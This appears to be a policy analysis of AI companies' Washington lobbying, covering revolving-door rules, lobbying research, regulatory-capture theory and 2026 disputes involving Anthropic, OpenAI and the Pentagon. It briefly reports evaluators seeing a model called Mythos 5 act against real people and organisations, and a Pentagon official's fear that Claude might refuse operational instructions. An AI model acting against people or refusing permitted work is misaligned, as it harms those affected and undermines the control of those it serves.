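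These rules allow the former secretary and other former Pentagon officials to lobby Congress. In their first week at the company, the former secretary could urge the Armed Services and Appropriations committees, which set the Pentagon's budget, to put more money into military AI. The company might have to report this as lobbying. Former senators, by contrast, have to wait two years before lobbying Congress, and former House members and senior congressional staff have to wait one.

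Whether the former secretary can work on a contract they once oversaw depends on what they did. If they personally chose the company for a $50 million contract in March 2026, they couldn't accept its pay until March 2027, so they couldn't have taken the job in November. More often, a contracting officer would have made the award. If the secretary then settled a dispute over the contract's terms, they could join the company and manage its work on the contract, but they could never argue the company's side to the government. If the contract was only one of thousands under the secretary's authority, the ban on arguing the company's side would end in September 2028. A later contract that the company won in a new competition would usually count as a new matter.

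| What the former secretary does for the company | First year | Second year | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the Defense Department for new business | No | Career staff only | Yes |
| Advises colleagues who ask for it | Mostly yes, but section 1045 may limit some of it | The same | Yes |
| Speaks to Congress | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Argues the company's side on a contract they worked on personally | No | No | No |

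It also matters whether the company first raised the job before September 15. If it did so in August, section 208 required the secretary to step aside from the company's business at once. If it first called in October, section 208 never applied. The public usually learns the date a company announced a hire, but not the date the conversation began.

### When a lobbyist's old boss leaves the Senate

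These rules are based on the assumption that a former official's contacts are worth something to an employer. Their value is hard to measure because people with good contacts usually also know a lot. A former Senate aide might earn a high fee because the senator takes their calls or because they understand tax law.

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) separates the value of a lobbyist's contacts from the value of their expertise by looking at what happens when a senator leaves office. A former aide to that senator who has become a lobbyist loses a contact in power but knows as much tax law as before. If clients had been paying for expertise alone, the lobbyist's revenue shouldn't change much.

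"Revolving Door Lobbyists" used lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008 to track the revenue of former congressional aides every six months. It compared 88 lobbyists whose former bosses had left the Senate with others whose former bosses, from the same party and chamber, were still in office. The lobbyists who lost their senator brought in 24% less revenue on average, a loss of about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist in the group.

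The timing makes the result more convincing. Lobbyists' revenue fell in the first six months after the senator left and was still about 20% lower three years later. It hadn't declined beforehand, as it might have if weak senators had employed weak aides. The drop was larger when the senator had sat on a powerful committee, at 36% for Finance and 31% for Appropriations. Lobbyists whose senators had sat on neither had no measurable loss. The average effect for departing House members was smaller, at about 8%, and could have been due to chance.

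Blanes i Vidal and colleagues thought this counted against explanations of lobbying based purely on expertise. Hall and Deardorff's account, for example, treats lobbying as help for allies and gives personal contacts a smaller role. But lobbyists kept most of their revenue after the senator left, so clients were evidently paying for other things as well.

The result is also hard to apply to a former Army secretary. The study measured what aides lost when their boss left power, but a former secretary was the boss, and many of the people who reported to them will still work for the Army. The result applies better to former Biden appointees, since most of their old bosses have also left power.

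Blanes i Vidal and colleagues cautioned that former agency staff may rely more on expertise than former congressional aides do. They also left out lobbyists who work directly for a company, because nobody can tell from a company's total spending what one employee brought in. Most of the former officials at OpenAI and Anthropic would be in that group if they lobbied. The study had no direct evidence that clients got better laws for their money.

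Some former officials help lobbyists without registering as lobbyists themselves, so a study of registered lobbyists misses their work. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d’Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2023) studies former congressional officials who join lobbying firms in this way. The former secretary in the example could do similar work.

### Whom lobbyists know and what they know

In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi compared contacts with expertise across the whole federal lobbying industry from 1999 to 2008, about 37,000 people. They counted lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to the politician's campaign, and as specialists if they worked mainly on a narrow range of issues.

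Lobbyists tended to follow the politicians they were connected to from one subject to another. If a member of Congress moved from a health committee to a defence one, lobbyists who had donated to that member became more likely to take on defence work. Expertise doesn't easily explain this, because a lobbyist doesn't become an expert on defence when a politician changes committee.

But Bertrand and colleagues also found signs that politicians wanted information. About 17% of the non-specialists connected to a typical politician belonged to the other party, and the share was about 9 percentage points higher among specialists. Politicians seem more willing to deal with someone from the other party when that person knows the subject well.

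Clients paid outside lobbying firms 3% to 5% more when the team included a relevant specialist, and 8% to 10% more when it included someone with a relevant connection. At an average price of $63,200 per report, a connection was worth roughly $5,000 to $6,300. When Bertrand and colleagues looked at individual lobbyists instead of teams, the premium for specialists disappeared, but the premium for connections mostly remained.

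Contacts may command a higher price than expertise simply because they are scarcer, even if they do no more to change policy. Few of the many people who can learn the details of a chip-export rule can get a committee chair to return a call. The connected lobbyist may also have earned the chair's trust by giving accurate information for years, in which case it is hard to separate the value of contacts from the value of expertise.

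Bertrand and colleagues also found that White House experience brought the highest premium of any background they examined. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have hired several people who worked there. The study found no sign that specialists could charge more when Congress became busy with their issue. Instead, lobbyists who weren't specialists started working on it. Something similar may be happening in AI, now that many more lobbyists report working on it.

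Donations are a poor measure of a former official's contacts in the Pentagon. A retired general may know many senior Army officers without ever having donated to a campaign.

### What investors thought a Pentagon appointment was worth

Luechinger and Moser studied how companies' share prices reacted to news that an executive would become a senior Defense Department official, or that the company had hired someone from the department. If the shares rise, investors presumably expect the company to profit from the appointment or hire.

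Shares move for many other reasons, so the study first estimated how each company's shares would normally have moved that day, given the market's move. The abnormal return is the actual move minus this estimate. If a stock that usually tracks the market rises 1% on a day when the market rises 0.2%, its abnormal return is 0.8%.

In an early version of their study, Luechinger and Moser looked at everyone who had held a Senate-confirmed post in the Defense Department under six administrations, from George H. W. Bush to Obama. They found 85 cases in which someone connected to a listed company joined the department and 85 in which a listed company hired a former official. The company's shares rose by an extra 0.82% on the day of the news when someone joined the department, and by an extra 0.79% when it hired a former official, though the evidence for the hiring effect was weaker. The effect of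 joining the department was larger for the most senior posts and for appointments that investors hadn't fully expected. It held up after further checks in the journal version, *The value of the revolving door* (2014).

Investors had good reason to judge carefully, since they lose money when they are wrong, but they may still have been mistaken. Share prices also don't show why investors expected higher profits. They may have thought that officials would do favours for a company, or that a former official would help it build what the military needed. Luechinger and Moser cited one earlier study that found no significant share-price effect from connections to Vice President Dick Cheney, and another that found a large effect for firms close to Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner.

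Investors often expect an appointment before it is announced, so the rise in share prices on the day understates its value. If they already think it is 60% likely, the announcement adds only the remaining 40% of the effect, and a rise of 0.8% would mean that the appointment was worth 2% in all. Koch, Luechinger and Moser, in *Prediction Markets, the True Value of the Revolving Door*, dealt with this by using betting markets to estimate how likely each appointment had seemed. They studied executives and directors who were candidates for cabinet posts in Trump's first administration and Biden's. After nominations, share prices rose strongly for companies connected to the nominees and fell modestly for those connected to the runners-up. This is newer evidence that investors value ties to government, but it concerns people going into the cabinet, not former officials going to companies.

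None of these studies looked at frontier AI developers, and their percentages don't transfer easily. Defence contractors depend on the Pentagon for much of their income, while most of OpenAI's comes from elsewhere. Applying a 0.79% rise to the company's $852 billion valuation would make a single hire worth about $6.7 billion, an implausible figure more than 30 times the maximum value of OpenAI's first big Pentagon contract.

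### What the hiring companies and the government gain

The best argument for hiring former officials is that selling to the government is difficult and unusual. A company has to deal with security approvals, budgets that Congress sets long in advance, and procurement rules that no other customer has. Someone who has bought software for the Army can tell engineers which features it needs and which it will never be able to use. This helps the Army as well as the company. The studies offer some evidence that clients value expertise, but Bertrand and colleagues measured expertise by how narrowly lobbyists specialised, which isn't the same as knowing how an agency works.

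Government can gain when people move between it and industry in either direction. One defence analyst, quoted by Luechinger and Moser, said that an appointee without experience in the industry is "lacking critical insight", but that such experience will inevitably affect the appointee's judgment. This seems even more true of AI, because a few companies hold so much of the knowledge about the most capable models. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, that the prospect of a well-paid job afterwards may help agencies recruit able people on government salaries. The same prospect could also make good staff leave sooner, while their contacts are still valuable.

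### Favours for a future employer

Critics worry most about what officials do before they leave. The clearest case is Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force acquisition official in the early 2000s. According to Luechinger and Moser, Druyun gave Boeing an inflated price on a contract for tanker aircraft and passed it confidential information about a competitor in return for a generous job. The law already forbids this kind of corruption, but an official can also go easy on a likely employer without ever discussing a job, and that would leave much less evidence.

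None of the three main studies measured how often this happens. Luechinger and Moser's results are consistent with it, but also with more innocent explanations. The hiring companies' Pentagon revenue doesn't settle the question either. POGO's *The Pentagon’s Revolving Door Keeps Spinning* (2022) counted 46 cases in 2021 of defence and security companies hiring former senior Pentagon officials, and reported that those contractors received more than $89.3 billion from the department that year. That total indicates how much money was at stake, but the largest contractors would have received billions whomever they hired, so it doesn't measure what the new employees brought in.

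A more informative study would compare officials who later joined a contractor with colleagues who did similar work but did not join it. It would test whether the first group awarded that contractor more money, or accepted worse terms, in their last years in office. This would require fairly complete career records, and public ones have large gaps. POGO's *Brass Parachutes*, an earlier count of such moves, missed many because it relied largely on what companies and individuals had reported about themselves.

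The other main objection is that former officials sell access. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues' results support it fairly directly, at least for lobbying firms and Congress. Clients paid less after the senator left office, so they had been paying partly for access to the senator. This is a problem even if every conversation is honest, because a company that can afford to hire a former secretary gets a hearing that a university or small nonprofit might not. The objection applies to OpenAI and Anthropic only to the extent that the former officials they hired use their contacts, and nobody outside the companies knows how much they do.

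The current rules are also weakest for the former officials who may be most useful to companies. AUSIS Journal's *Slowing the Pentagon’s Revolving Door* (2026) argued that companies value senior policy officials more than the staff who carry out purchases, because senior officials keep their influence when they leave. Yet a contracting officer who worked on a company's contract can never represent the company on it, while an official who changed how the whole department buys software faces only temporary limits.

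Blanes i Vidal and colleagues thought cooling-off periods could work well, since contacts lose their value when the people in power move on. If a contact will be useful for four years, a one-year ban removes about a quarter of its value and a two-year ban about half. Longer bans might discourage technical people from taking government jobs, but how much would depend on what the bans covered. An engineer who couldn't work for any AI company for two years after leaving the Pentagon would probably never go there, while one who only had to avoid calling former colleagues would lose very little unless the next employer wanted to pay for those calls.

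## Whether this presence has changed policy

When David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, Congress had not passed any law regulating frontier AI developers. A year later, states had passed transparency laws, the White House had set up a review of new models, and federal agencies had acted against both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What would count as capture

Researchers use "capture" more strictly than politicians do. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a book on the subject, define it as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of the book, notes that even the editors doubted that any real case would meet this definition without controversy.

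*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 interview study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, drops the requirement of a pattern and defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Neither a bad policy that companies had no part in nor a good policy that they lobbied for counts as capture.

Regulatory capture can produce too much regulation or too little. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory, established companies want strict rules such as licensing because these keep newcomers out. Later researchers added cases in which companies get weaker rules than the public needs.

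The public interest is the hardest part to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested using the aims that Congress has written into law, and treating capture as a matter of degree. That could work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has a detailed statute, but it helps much less with frontier AI because Congress hasn't said what regulating it should achieve. The people Wei and colleagues interviewed gave 14 different goals for AI regulation, and preventing harm was the only one that most of them mentioned.

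A policy with an innocent explanation can look like industry capture from outside. For example, a May draft of the June 2026 order on reviewing AI models would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some in the industry wanted 14, and the president settled on 30.

| What might have happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Capture: officials cut the period to please the companies, at the public's expense | Advice from government testers that 30 days was too short, and signs that officials overrode it because of company pressure |
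| Persuasion: the companies showed that 30 days was enough | Technical evidence that independent testers checked and accepted |
| Existing agreement: officials already wanted a short review | Drafts or statements from before the companies got involved |
| Ordinary access: officials listened to the companies but decided for other reasons | Records of meetings, but no change that matches the companies' requests |

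More than one of these explanations can be true. Trump put off signing an earlier version because he worried it would hinder innovation, so he and the companies agreed at least in part. This agreement doesn't explain why he chose 30 days instead of 14 or 60.

Much of the older research would not have separated these explanations either. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013) pointed out that many studies had found that government decisions matched an industry's wishes, but few had shown that capture was the cause. Sometimes they match because a policy is good for both the industry and the public.

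### What experts saw in 2024

Wei and colleagues made an early map of how companies influence American AI policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people who included a congressional staffer, academics, think-tank experts and grantmakers. They showed each interviewee a list of possible channels and asked which mattered most. The most common answers were:

- agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials consider (15 interviews)
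- advocacy, such as private meetings, dinners and panels (13)
- influence over academic research, for example through funding (10)
- managing information, by withholding some facts and publicising others (9)
- the status of company executives and engineers, which makes officials defer to them (7)
- influence over the media (7).

A Washington office does several of these things. A company manages information when it demonstrates only tasks its model does well, even if everything it shows is true. A briefing on which risks to worry about can set an agenda even if the company doesn't ask for a law.

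Companies can also set the agenda by acting first. One interviewee worried that voluntary announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models, in effect determine what regulators consider. Anthropic's later request for a law requiring developers to publish their risk evaluations fits this pattern. Wei and colleagues added that such agenda-setting isn't always harmful.

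Most interviewees didn't think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about the companies' influence. Their main fear was weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI rules against competitors. One thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run can cost a billion dollars, presumably because few newcomers could afford one anyway. This counts somewhat against Sacks's theory. But a former congressional staffer suggested a subtler version, in which a large company asks lawmakers to require what it already does, so that only its competitors have to spend more.

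The study has important limits. Wei and colleagues didn't choose interviewees at random or approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They counted the interviews in which a channel of influence came up, but those counts are weak evidence of how much it changed policy. They also set out to study harmful influence and left out ways companies might improve policy.

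The interviews are also old for such a fast-changing subject. In early 2024 OpenAI had only a handful of people in Washington. One interviewee argued that developers weren't trying to use regulation to protect their market position because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully, which they plainly have now.

### What newer studies add

If companies get their way by overwhelming officials with technical material, their written comments to agencies should contain a lot of it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,664 comments responding to 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. The study used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared the citations across different kinds of commenter.

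Universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and legal sources than businesses did in comments of the same length. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture policy through information.

This is useful evidence about the most open channel, but we can learn little from it about the private ones. Tran and colleagues measured what commenters gave to agencies, not what the agencies did with it. A company with a Washington office can also present its best evidence in a meeting, and that evidence won't appear in any public file.

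Earlier research on federal rules, which Tran and colleagues review, is mixed. Some studies found that businesses have more influence than other commenters over final rules. But a study of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a public comment. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, possibly to protect themselves in court. Officials may likewise listen carefully to OpenAI and then reject its proposals.

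*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) used a looser test and found many more signs of capture. It examined 100 news articles about the European Union's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, rather than about Washington, and found 249 instances that fitted one of 27 patterns of corporate capture. Among the most common was the argument that regulation stifles innovation. An executive's statement to that effect counts even if it is true or nobody believes it, so the total can't be read as 249 changes in policy.

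Influence on an agenda may be easier to find before anyone has written a bill. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looks for it in six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, by identifying ideas about AI that came up repeatedly. This could show that senators and executives talk about AI in the same way, but it would be harder to show that the senators got their ideas from the executives, since both could have got them from the same newspapers.

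Research might not be a fully independent check on any of this. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that companies are already manipulating research on information technology, and that researchers face lenient rules on disclosing company funding. An aide who looks for a second opinion after a briefing could find work that the industry paid for.

There is also disagreement about whether AI regulation is especially easy to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that it is, because lawmakers know how little they understand and turn for help to the dominant companies, which have their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives two reasons to doubt that developers would dominate a regulator. In recent decades, technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, and AI threatens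 the income of many other powerful groups, such as lawyers, universities and media companies, which would also lobby the regulator. The music industry's heavy lobbying on AI and copyright fits the second reason. But few of those groups know much about testing a frontier model, so developers could still dominate the more technical questions.

### State transparency laws

The clearest published claim of success concerns state laws. Curi reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had "successfully influenced" the AI transparency laws in California and New York. California's governor signed that state's law in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the other that December.

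Curi didn't say which provisions OpenAI had changed, so it is hard to tell how much influence the company had. Persuading California to drop an audit requirement would show much more influence than getting a definition corrected. The best evidence would be an early draft, OpenAI's suggested changes and the final text.

Anthropic could claim some credit too, because it endorsed the California bill before it became law. The two companies may have wanted the same provisions, or each may have got some of what it wanted. Lawmakers might also have been determined to pass a transparency law already, and welcomed a developer's endorsement without changing the bill.

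Neither law is much evidence for or against the value of a Washington office. OpenAI and Anthropic were still working from shared desks there when the governors signed the laws, and lobbying in Sacramento or Albany requires different contacts. The laws do suggest that OpenAI had reason to expand its state team in 2026.

### A voluntary review of new models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly asked for something stronger than the June 2026 review, although critics of the industry might reasonably see the fact that it is voluntary as a victory for the companies. OpenAI's requests include mandatory review, and Anthropic's include a legal duty to work with independent evaluators.

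The companies may have privately preferred a voluntary system. Wei and colleagues wrote that many companies support regulation much less in private than they do in public. But Trump was himself worried about slowing innovation, and no statute would have let him require a licence. He would probably have chosen a voluntary review even if neither company had opened an office in Washington.

Influence is easier to detect in the details of a policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly sent the White House joint edits to a draft of the framework. If officials accepted them, the companies changed the policy.

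### The failure of federal preemption

Many technology companies want federal law to override state AI laws, but Congress has so far refused. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republican lawmakers were trying again in November 2025. The executive branch has also tried. EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025, according to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

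In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft compromise, the 269-page Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

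A bipartisan draft proposed a three-year preemption of state AI laws. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Smith expects state laws to keep diverging after the midterms but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

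This is good evidence that the industry can't get whatever it wants from Congress, even with far more lobbyists than its opponents. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic supported California's law, so it would have lost something if Congress had overridden state laws without replacing them. OpenAI had already started working around Congress by encouraging states to copy one another.

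### Anthropic against the Pentagon

For a while Claude was the only AI model that the military could use in classified settings, but by March 2026 the Pentagon was removing it. This suggests that having staff, customers and former officials in Washington doesn't give a company control over policy.

Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still banned mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. In January Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the court's opinion, Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and demanded that Anthropic accept the new terms by February 27. The company refused on February 26.

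The Pentagon had offered to include some of Anthropic's own wording on surveillance and autonomy, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Anthropic thought the department could still set those limits aside when it wanted to. On February 27 Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, a decision he made formal on March 3. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

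*Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports the government's side, as told on a podcast by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. After American forces captured Venezuela's leader in January, Anthropic asked the defence contractor Palantir whether Claude had been used in the raid, a question Anthropic called routine. Michael worried that Claude might refuse an instruction during the next operation and put soldiers at risk, and realised that the military had no alternative to Claude. Michael said Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department, which made the Pentagon's leaders more nervous.

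A customer's dependence can hurt the seller. A company that makes itself hard to replace may expect more bargaining power, but its customer may look for a replacement before it needs one.

Anthropic fought the decision in two courts, because Hegseth had designated it under two different laws:

- In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic.
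- On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority found it reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in Defense Department work, as Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, explained.

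On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, it argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

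Anthropic tried and failed to persuade the Pentagon to accept its limits. This wasn't quite a failed lobbying campaign, though, because Anthropic could have kept its contract by accepting the Pentagon's terms and chose to keep its limits instead.

OpenAI's part in the dispute is harder to interpret. Hours after Hegseth's announcement, Altman said that OpenAI had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. The agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. OpenAI seemed to have won limits much like the ones Anthropic wanted, but Bloomberg pointed out that the wording on force was close to the Pentagon's existing policy and did not ban fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI may have secured the provision on force by asking for something the department already accepted.

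OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. Michael later said he wanted to do that, but gave a different reason, that he needed more than one supplier. OpenAI said it disagreed with the decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon went ahead with the label even though it needed OpenAI's help to replace Claude.

### Two withdrawn models and a federal investigation

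On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company got them back online on July 1, Conner wrote in Lawfare. Anthropic had itself spent years asking the government to use export controls to restrict the sale of advanced chips to Chinese developers.

Anthropic's people in Washington were negotiating with the department while the models were offline, and the models' return after 19 days could be a sign that they were effective. It would count as influence only if they got a better or faster deal than the department would have offered anyway. The department might always have intended a short interruption, or Anthropic might have given it everything it asked for.

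The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has also put pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, CBS News reported. It was reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month Axios reported that the commission had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and made similar demands of people at other AI companies.

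The FTC didn't need a new law to investigate the two companies, so their allies in Congress had no bill to stop. The investigation makes it implausible that the companies control the whole federal government, though they could still have a lot of influence over another part of it. It isn't a finding that either company did anything wrong. In early October, Gold described a warm welcome for the industry at the White House. That month the FTC was pursuing the industry's executives, and Axios reported on October 24 that lawmakers were losing patience with them.

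### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It is unusually good evidence of what a company asks for in private, since lobbying reports don't include draft text. The Next Web reported these provisions:

- Outside evaluators would not need a licence.
- The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
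- The bill would override some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would still have regulated developers, which was consistent with Anthropic's public support for regulation, but the details would clearly have helped the company. If in June the only way to stop a model had been to go to court, the Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge before Anthropic withdrew anything.

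A respectable public argument supports the same provision. Lin had found that the administration unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. A government that can pull a product without going to court could use that power against any company that criticises it, and the threat alone might keep others quiet.

The main objection is that officials may not be able to prove an imminent catastrophe in time. British evaluators who saw Anthropic's Mythos 5 act against real people and organisations couldn't fully explain why it did so, and a judge would want a better explanation. A lower standard of proof, or a short pause while the court decides, would protect companies from arbitrary orders without requiring so much certainty. Whether the provision serves the public therefore depends on how one weighs the likelihood of a dangerous model against that of an official abusing the power to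 block one.

The rule on evaluators raises a similar problem. Requiring licences could slow down testing if few evaluators qualified, but without them a developer might be able to hire whoever was least likely to find anything wrong.

A company's self-interest in a regulation doesn't show whether the regulation serves the public. In the 2000s the cigarette maker Philip Morris lobbied hard for federal regulation of tobacco, which many public health experts also wanted. Wallach thought the company probably wanted rules that would keep out smaller competitors, and criticised a chapter by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, for overlooking this possibility. The chapter had presented tobacco regulation as a case of an agency overcoming capture.

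Anthropic's draft hasn't become law, so it can't be an example of capture yet. If Congress passed it in place of the stronger bill, that would be a sign of influence. To call it capture, a critic would also have to show that the stronger bill was better for the public. Critics have already influenced Anthropic, which agreed to change the draft's wording on state laws after safety advocates objected.

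### OpenAI's "speed limits"

OpenAI made its own proposal soon afterwards for what Axios, on November 1, called "speed limits". Any such rule could help or hurt the company that proposes it, depending on what it measures and when it starts.

If the law capped how much more computing power a developer could use for each new model, a company that had just trained the largest model would keep its lead, because its rivals would need several new models to catch up. A minimum testing period before each release would instead most hinder a company that releases new models often, which might well be OpenAI. Both rules would slow AI down and could make it safer.

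OpenAI would show public spirit more convincingly if it supported a limit that would bind it before its rivals, or let an independent body set the limit. Supporting a limit it never expected to reach would be very weak evidence of public spirit.

### Why results can't show what caused them

The share of a company's requests that the government grants is a poor measure of its influence, because companies choose what to ask for. Suppose one company makes ten requests and gets eight, all of which officials had already planned to grant. Another makes ten difficult requests and gets two, neither of which would have happened without it. The first has the higher success rate, but only the second changed policy. This problem arises with OpenAI, which turned to asking for state laws partly because a federal one looked out of reach.

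Companies also lobby hardest when they are in trouble. Anthropic's spending rose sharply in the year when the Pentagon and the Commerce Department acted against it. The trouble was probably one reason for the increase, so comparing spending with results could lead someone to conclude that lobbying had made things worse.

Rivals make it even harder to see what any one company achieved. A group with money from Anthropic supports candidates who favour safety rules, while another with money from OpenAI's president opposes strict regulation. If the two are evenly matched, neither may appear to affect policy, even though policy could change a great deal if one of them stopped.

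The most successful lobbying may leave almost no evidence. After a conversation with a company, a committee chair can drop a bill without a vote or an explanation. Most bills fail without any such conversation, so a bill's failure isn't evidence of influence.

Dated drafts would be the most useful evidence of whether the companies changed policy. If Protect Democracy's lawsuit leads to the release of the review framework, researchers could compare it line by line with the earlier draft and the companies' joint edits. The comparison would show what the companies wanted and whether they got it. To learn why officials agreed, researchers would also need the officials' notes on whether they thought the companies were right.
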